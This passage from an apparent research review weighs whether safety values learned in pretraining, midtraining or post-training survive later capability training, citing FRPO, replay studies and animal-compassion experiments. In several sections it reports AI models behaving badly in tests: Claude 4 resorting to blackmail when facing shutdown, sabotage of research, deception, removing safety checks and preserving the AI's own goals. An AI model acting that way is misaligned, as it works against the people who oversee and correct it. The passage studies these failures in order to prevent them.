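Replay and KL penalties work only if whoever trains the model later uses them. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, instead changed the original safety training. Their method, FRPO, looks for a model that would keep a high safety reward even after the most damaging change within a fixed KL distance. Solving for that worst case gives a new objective for each prompt:

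$$J=-\lambda\log\mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{-r/\lambda}\right]\approx\mathbb{E}[r]-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)}{2\lambda},$$

where $r$ is the reward. The approximation holds when $\lambda$ is large, and as $\lambda$ grows without limit the method becomes ordinary GRPO.

A smaller $\lambda$ puts more weight on the worst answers. Suppose one model gets a reward of 0.9 on every answer, while another gets 1 on 90% of its answers and 0 on the rest. Both average 0.9, but with $\lambda=0.2$ the objective is 0.9 for the first and only 0.45 for the second. The second model is more fragile because later training can lower its average reward just by making its existing bad answers more common.

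The team trained Mistral and Qwen models on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, using either GRPO or FRPO. The two methods produced similar safety scores, but the FRPO models kept more of their safety during SFT on Alpaca or on school maths problems, and did so without learning less. After the maths training, Mistral scored 56.2% on the maths test with FRPO and 55.5% with GRPO.

The team also continued training with RL that rewarded only helpfulness, which is close to an RL ablation. Safety fell in every model. It fell less with smaller values of $\lambda$, but those models gained slightly less helpfulness. The team measured safety with StrongREJECT, and answers became much longer during this training, so some of the fall may reflect more detailed harmful answers rather than fewer refusals.

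FRPO slows the decay but doesn't stop it, so it may reduce the need for replay but probably won't remove it. In another experiment, Sabbaghi and colleagues had each model write new answers to 5% of the safety prompts and added these answers to its maths training. With this replay, FRPO preserved safety better than GRPO did.

### Choosing the replay share

None of these studies tried several replay shares, and none replayed safety data during RL. OpenAI's 5% of trait data was enough to teach new behaviour, so it is a reasonable upper end for a first search. A developer could proceed as follows:

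1. Set aside safety prompts that replay will never use, including some kinds of harmful request that are missing from the replay set. Add harmless lookalikes and capability tests, and score the starting checkpoint on all of them.
2. Build the replay set from varied harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes. In two of Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's Mistral runs, raising the harmless share from 30% to 50% cut over-refusal by 11 to 15 points, while attack success rose by 1 to 6 points.
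3. Start short runs from the same checkpoint with 0%, 0.5%, 2% and 5% replay, matched for compute.
4. Choose the smallest share that keeps the loss on every held-out test within a margin set in advance.
5. Test again during the full run, especially after adding new kinds of task, because a share that was enough for 500 updates may be too small for 50,000.
6. To test for suppression, add replay to the run that had none, and give the same data to a control that never had safety training.

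In RL, an early sign that the share of replayed safety data is too low is a rising proportion of replay groups with mixed scores, which are the only groups GRPO learns from. If a model handles a prompt properly 99.9% of the time, about 1.6% of groups of sixteen answers include a failure. At 98% the figure is 28%, and at 90% it is 81%. More mixed groups mean more safety updates, so if the proportion keeps rising anyway, replay is not keeping up with the decay. If held-out scores fall while answers to the replayed prompts still look safe, this suggests that the replayed prompts don't cover enough kinds of cases, and adding more copies of them won't help.

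When the share of replayed safety data is too high, over-refusal rises, or capability scores fall further below those of the run without replay than the reduction in capability training would explain. Another sign is that the model keeps improving on the replayed prompts but not on held-out ones. The developer should then reduce the share or the weight on safety examples, and use more varied prompts.

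## Whether values learned early need upkeep

Replaying safety data takes up training time and can make a model refuse harmless requests. Developers could skip it if values learned in pretraining or midtraining lasted on their own. The argument that values need upkeep has three premises:

1. Later training changes the weights that carry a model's values.
2. Nothing in a mixture without safety data pushes those weights back.
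3. Values learned early are as exposed to these changes as values learned late.

If all three premises are true, any value fades once training stops reinforcing it, no matter when the model learned it. But each premise could be true for some kinds of training and false for others.

### Whether later training changes the weights that carry values

Compassion for animals is a convenient value to study because ordinary safety data rarely covers it, so later training is unlikely to reinforce it by accident. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a Llama 3.1 8B model midtrained on 3,000 synthetic documents about compassion for animals. They used SFT to train one copy on 5,000 coding examples and another on 5,000 general instructions from Dolly, with identical settings. They trained two more copies with GRPO, one on 1,500 coding prompts and the other on 1,500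 general requests. A judge model scored each copy's answers to ANIMA, a set of questions about situations that affect animals, by the share of ethical criteria they met.

| Training after midtraining | 30 English questions | All 114 questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | about 44% |
| SFT on coding | 65.2% | about 53% |
| SFT on general instructions | 35.7% | about 26% |
| GRPO on coding | – | 30.3% |
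| GRPO on general requests | – | 15.4% |

The approximate figures combine the published averages for English and for other languages.

SFT on general instructions cut the English score by 24.5 points. SFT on coding did not detectably lower it, though the 95% confidence interval allows for a loss of about 5 points. Seawell and colleagues suggest that general instructions compete with compassion for the same internal representations, while code mostly uses different ones. The pattern held in other languages, even though all the SFT data was in English.

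The GRPO results fit this explanation less well. The coding run lowered the score by about 14 points, so training on code is not always harmless. The drop is also surprising given Chen and colleagues' evidence that RL causes less forgetting than SFT. These GRPO runs may have made the answers worse in general. On MORU, a multilingual test of moral reasoning under uncertainty, both GRPO models scored below 30%, while both SFT models scored above 50%.

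It is also unclear how much of the fall after SFT on general instructions was a loss of compassion. The model's score on ANIMA's control questions fell by 33 points, and its English MORU score fell from 58.0% to 46.4%. Poorer answers overall would lower all of these scores. The experiment lacked a comparison with a Llama model that had the same SFT but never saw the compassion documents. If that model also scored near 36%, it would mean the SFT had erased the documents' effect, whereas a score near 10% would mean much of the effect had survived.

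An earlier experiment comes closer to showing erasure. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) taught compassion to one model with documents and to another with questions and answers. The first scored 77% on an earlier version of ANIMA and the second 40%, but this advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that developers may have to preserve such values deliberately. The original advantage may be partly due to the amount of training data, because the first model trained on 5.12 million tokens about compassion and the second on only 0.19 million.

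Later training can weaken an early value within a few thousand examples, but the effect depends heavily on the kind of training. Neither mixture in the SFT comparison contained examples teaching compassion, yet one cut the score by about two-fifths and the other did not detectably lower it.

### Whether anything else in the mixture pushes back

Training on a capability reward can raise safety scores, even though the reward doesn't depend on whether answers are ethical. OpenAI made three versions of a pretrained model the size of o4-mini. The first was trained on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) from Tice and colleagues' work in which an AI chooses well. The second was trained on the same number of documents in which an AI chooses badly, and the third skipped this stage. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on maths, coding and question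 answering, with no safety training.

During RL, scores improved on every chat test except the one for blackmail. The tests covered behaviours including deception in conversations drawn from ChatGPT traffic, compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec and willingness to remove safety checks. These improvements are good evidence that some unrewarded behaviours don't decay when the RL mixture contains no safety data.

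However, these models had been taught little safety behaviour that they could lose, and a model that already behaves well might not improve in the same way. Better reasoning could explain some of the rise, since the models reasoned before answering. The models may also have recognised the tests, and OpenAI lists controlling for this as future work. In o3's capability run, by contrast, misaligned actions became more common or stayed similarly common in many of the alignment tests.

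General training data can also contain safety behaviour. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models on about 10,000 general examples, such as ordinary instructions and school maths problems. Each model had written the reasoning and answers in its own training data, and none of the prompts came from safety datasets. The table shows attack success rates in percent, averaged over seven tests.

| Model | Ordinary: before SFT | Ordinary: after SFT | Safety-midtrained: before SFT | Safety-midtrained: after SFT |
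|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30.4 | 26.3 | 8.4 | 11.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.1 | 13.6 | 6.6 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.4 | 11.6 | 4.9 | 5.1 |

The ordinary models became safer without any safety examples. One reason may be the system prompt used in both the training data and the tests, which describes "a helpful and safe AI assistant" that thinks about the consequences of its response. But the prompt cannot be the whole explanation, because the 4-billion-parameter model's rate was 29.1% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the training answers instead.

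Practice at reasoning about consequences in harmless tasks doesn't seem to be enough either. When the team ran midtraining on general prompts alone, in its usual format, the attack success rate on three tests was 46.6%, compared with an average of 42.3% for the base model. So it is unclear what made the ordinary models safer. An experimenter who removes safety data should at least check the system prompts and written reasoning in the remaining data. But a system prompt doesn't guarantee that values will be maintained. Seawell's SFT runs all used one that asked for a harmless assistant, and compassion still fell after training on general instructions.

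Practice in risky situations may help preserve safety even when the reward does not depend on it. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, used ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks with simulated tools. Most requests are legitimate but easy to handle dangerously, such as freeing disk space on a computer that also holds important files. All four open models scored poorly at first because they tended to act before gathering information. Plaut used preference tuning on half the tasks to make the models safer, then more helpful, and tested them on the other half.

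Plaut measured persistence as the share of the safety-trained model's lead over a model trained only for helpfulness that remained after the helpfulness stage. That share was 84%. For example, if the helpfulness-only model scored 1.0 for safety and the safety-trained model 2.0, the model that went through both stages would score 1.84.

Two features of the experiment made safety more likely to persist. The preference tuning penalised movement away from the safety-trained model. Helpfulness and safety scores also had almost no correlation in the training data ($R^2=0.01$), and Cho and colleagues' covariance result predicts that safety will hold steady when it is independent of success. Among the finished models, however, safer ones were consistently less helpful ($R^2=0.77$), so stronger training for helpfulness might have reduced safety more.

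### Whether early values are better protected

If models are elastic and tend to return to their pretrained behaviour, values from pretraining should outlast values from post-training. The largest test of this idea is in *Alignment Pretraining*, for which Tice and colleagues pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each. For one model, about 1% of the tokens came from synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts well. They then tested the models on questions that offer an aligned action and a tempting misaligned one, such as designing a successor that will keep the AI's own goals.

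Before post-training, the model with the added documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 45% for the model without them. Both models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, with about 150,000 safety examples, and the same preference tuning, with about 26,000. Afterwards, with a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the rates were 9% and 34%. The documents covered the same scenarios as these questions, which favours the model trained on them. But before post-training, that model also had a much lower rate on questions from a textbook that none of the documents covered (6% against 40%).

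Because post-training included safety data, those results don't show whether the early values needed upkeep. In a more relevant follow-up experiment, Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, with no safety data. Throughout this fine-tuning, misalignment stayed close to its level at the end of post-training, with no sign of elasticity.

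The models kept the improvements from post-training as well as those from pretraining, so the experiment is evidence that values can persist, but not that early values are specially protected. The extra training kept the models practised at multiple-choice questions, so a change of format is unlikely to have distorted the scores the way it did after Minder and colleagues' chemistry training. However, the extra training was SFT and less than a fifth as long as the main SFT stage, and none of the models had been through RL.

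Early values did not reliably protect against training that pushed directly towards harm. The team fine-tuned four model variants on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations. All four became broadly misaligned, and the model trained on the positive documents was not consistently better than the others. OpenAI's trait model held up much better against bad medical advice. This may be because it had learned from rewards for its own answers rather than from documents about AI systems, but the two experiments also used very different models.

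OpenAI's midtraining study suggests that the documents' influence was narrow. After RL, the version with positive documents still did best on Tice and colleagues' questions and the version with negative documents did worst, though the gaps were smaller than in the original study. On most chat tests, these two versions scored about the same. The positive documents helped on the blackmail test, but the negative ones led to better behaviour on a test of concern for human well-being. On agentic tests, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

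The team writes that the documents' effects tend to disappear after reasoning training. Failure to generalise seems to explain much of this better than decay does. On the multiple-choice questions, the scores of the version with positive documents stayed level or fell only slightly during RL, so the model kept most of what the documents had taught directly. The differences between versions shrank as the tests became less like the documents.

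On the chat tests, both versions with documents did at least as well as the version without any. Tice and colleagues similarly found that, after post-training, the model with extra documents about misbehaving AI was less misaligned than the one with no added documents. Both teams suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in later training. If so, some of the lasting benefit comes from knowing about alignment rather than from an early disposition to act well.

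Safety midtraining taught refusals more directly, and Zhao and colleagues measure most clearly how well those refusals last. During general-only SFT, the midtrained models' attack success rates rose by 2.8, 1.0 and 0.2 points. Each figure compares a model with its own starting checkpoint, so it measures decay. With at most 300 prompts in each test, the two smaller changes could be due to chance.

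Even a one-point rise could matter if it continued. If the increase from 6.6% to 7.6% in the 4-billion-parameter model was real, and every further run of the same length changed the log-odds by the same amount, the attack success rate would be about 24% after ten runs. If the rise was a one-off adjustment to the new data, the rate would stay near 8%. A single score at the end of a short run fits both possibilities. The general-only GRPO run was short too, with 5,000 prompts and eight answers to each, or 40,000 answers. Beam's RL training generated at least 2,500 times as many.

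The stage at which a model learns safety can matter even when the data is the same. Zhao and colleagues used one set of reasoning examples either for SFT or for midtraining. The attack success rate was 22.8% after SFT and 7.5% after midtraining. This shows that midtraining taught safety better, but not that safety learned in midtraining lasts longer. Testing that would require bringing an early-trained and a late-trained model to the same safety score, then giving both the same capability training.

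The amount of early training may explain part of the difference between studies. Tice and colleagues used about 5.5 billion tokens of positive documents, and Zhao and colleagues used about 200 million tokens that mixed safety with general tasks. Brazilek and Tidmarsh used about 5 million, and their model's advantage vanished. The models that Minder and colleagues trained on values from the start also kept their lead after chemistry training, although their scores fell. These studies measured different values in different models, so they are only weak evidence that more early training makes values last longer.

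### Situations that the safety data never covered

A model can also behave badly because its training didn't cover the situation it is in. Kutasov and colleagues attribute Claude 4's blackmail in fictional tests mainly to such gaps in its safety training. They also considered whether the safety training had encouraged the blackmail by mistake, or whether capability training had generalised badly.

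On their account, the model fell back on expectations from pretraining. In many science fiction stories, AI systems turn on people, and a scenario about an AI facing shutdown resembles the opening of such a story. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This suggests that the model was partly departing from the character it learned in safety training.

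If pretraining expectations cause the problem, changing them should help. The team trained models on stories about AI systems that behave admirably and on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. The best mixture reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. Models that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, which suggests they hadn't just memorised it.

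The team also compared several kinds of SFT data for Claude Sonnet 4, using the average rate of misbehaviour on three honeypots:

| Training data | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| No additional data | 22% |
| 10,000 scenarios like the tests, in which the AI declines the unethical option | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with answers that discuss the ethical reasons | about 3% |
| A larger set of those scenarios (85 million tokens) | about 1% |
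| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas (3 million tokens) | about 1% |

The advice conversations worked with far less data, even though the user faced the dilemma in them, rather than the AI as in the tests. Answer quality was crucial. When the team skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the rate rose to 19%.

Training on scenarios close to the tests can also hide a wider problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on such scenarios and almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on scenarios close to the tests.

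More varied RL training also helped. The team added tool definitions and more complex system prompts to chat tasks that contained harmful requests, without changing the requests themselves. Although the tools were never useful for the task, scores on the honeypots, which tested situations that the training didn't contain, improved slightly but significantly faster than with the plain chats.

To test whether early values persist, Kutasov and colleagues ran RL on four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had trained on constitution documents. Alignment continued to improve in all four versions during RL, and those three kept their advantage over the fourth. Because the RL tasks all targeted harmlessness, the experiment shows that early values and later safety training work well together, but it doesn't show that early values survive without safety training.

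The same limitation weakens the team's argument that capability training did not cause the blackmail. They point partly to alignment improving throughout RL, but a run made up of harmlessness tasks can't show whether capability tasks do damage. The success of the documents and the advice data is better evidence that gaps in coverage caused the blackmail, although better data could also compensate for damage from another source.

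Two results from other teams fit the coverage explanation. Misalignment rose slightly during post-training for the model with positive documents in *Alignment Pretraining*. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch, because their documents dealt with deception and power-seeking while the post-training safety data mostly dealt with misuse by users. Zhao and colleagues tried the same kind of documents on Qwen3-4B and then fine-tuned it on general data. Attacks succeeded 14.5% of the time, compared with 13.6% for the ordinary model. Reading about AI systems that don't seek power evidently did little to make the model refuse harmful requests. (The comparison is rough, because different models wrote the answers for the two SFT sets.)

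### Persistence, upkeep or coverage

The studies differ in whether later training really left out safety data:

| Study | Later training | Safety data in later training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Alignment Pretraining*, main experiment | SFT and preference tuning | Yes | 9% misaligned choices, against 34% without the documents |
| *Alignment Pretraining*, follow-up | SFT on multiple-choice questions and Python | No | Little change |
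| OpenAI | SFT and RL on maths, coding and question answering | No | Advantage remained on questions close to the documents, but not on agentic tests |
| Kutasov and colleagues | RL on harmlessness tasks | Yes | Advantage remained and scores improved |
| Zhao and colleagues, SFT | General instructions and maths | Only in the system prompt | Attack success rose by 0.2 to 2.8 points |
| Zhao and colleagues, GRPO | General tasks | No safety prompts or safety reward | Final safety 1.4 points lower than with safety data (Qwen3-4B) |
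| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | SFT on general instructions | No | Advantage disappeared |
| Seawell and colleagues, SFT on coding | Coding examples | Only in the system prompt | No detectable loss |
| Seawell and colleagues, SFT on instructions | General instructions | Only in the system prompt | Compassion score fell by 24.5 points |
| Plaut (safety learned late) | Preference tuning for helpfulness | No safety objective, but risky tasks | 84% of the safety gain remained |

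Short runs provide good evidence that values persist. The models in Tice and colleagues' follow-up, the models in Zhao and colleagues' general-only training, and Plaut's agents all kept most of their safety. But these experiments were all far shorter than a large RL run, and in most of them the later training gave models little incentive to behave worse. They therefore provide little evidence about whether values would persist when a model can earn reward by cheating.

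The drop in compassion after training on general instructions and the loss of refusals in Minder and colleagues' chemistry training both fit the view that values need upkeep. However, the absence of safety data can't be the only cause, because SFT on the same number of coding examples did not reduce compassion. The content of the later data matters at least as much as the lack of safety examples, so a developer can't calculate how much upkeep a model needs from the length of its capability training alone.

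The third view is that how well safety training covers new situations matters more than decay. It accounts for Claude 4's failures as an agent, the narrow effect of OpenAI's documents and the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5's test scores and its wider behaviour. But few of these studies tested unfamiliar situations at the checkpoint where safety data stopped, which makes a gap in coverage hard to tell from decay. A model also can't use email for blackmail until it learns to use email, so an existing gap may show up only after capability training and look like a loss of values.

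One experiment could compare all three views. The experimenter would test the starting checkpoint on situations that the safety data covered and on situations it didn't, run a long stage of capability RL without safety data, and test again. If values persist, both scores should hold steady. If values need upkeep, the score on covered situations should start high and fall. If coverage is the main problem, that score should hold steady, while the score on uncovered situations should be poor from the start. Using scenarios simple enough for the starting model to complete would keep new abilities from distorting the comparison.

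Until someone runs that experiment, a limited budget for safety data is probably best used to cover new kinds of situation, since several teams have found that training on more of the same data generalises poorly. Refusals of plainly harmful requests are an exception. Models can quickly start refusing less often during ordinary fine-tuning, and replaying a few thousand examples was enough to preserve refusals in Minder and colleagues' models.
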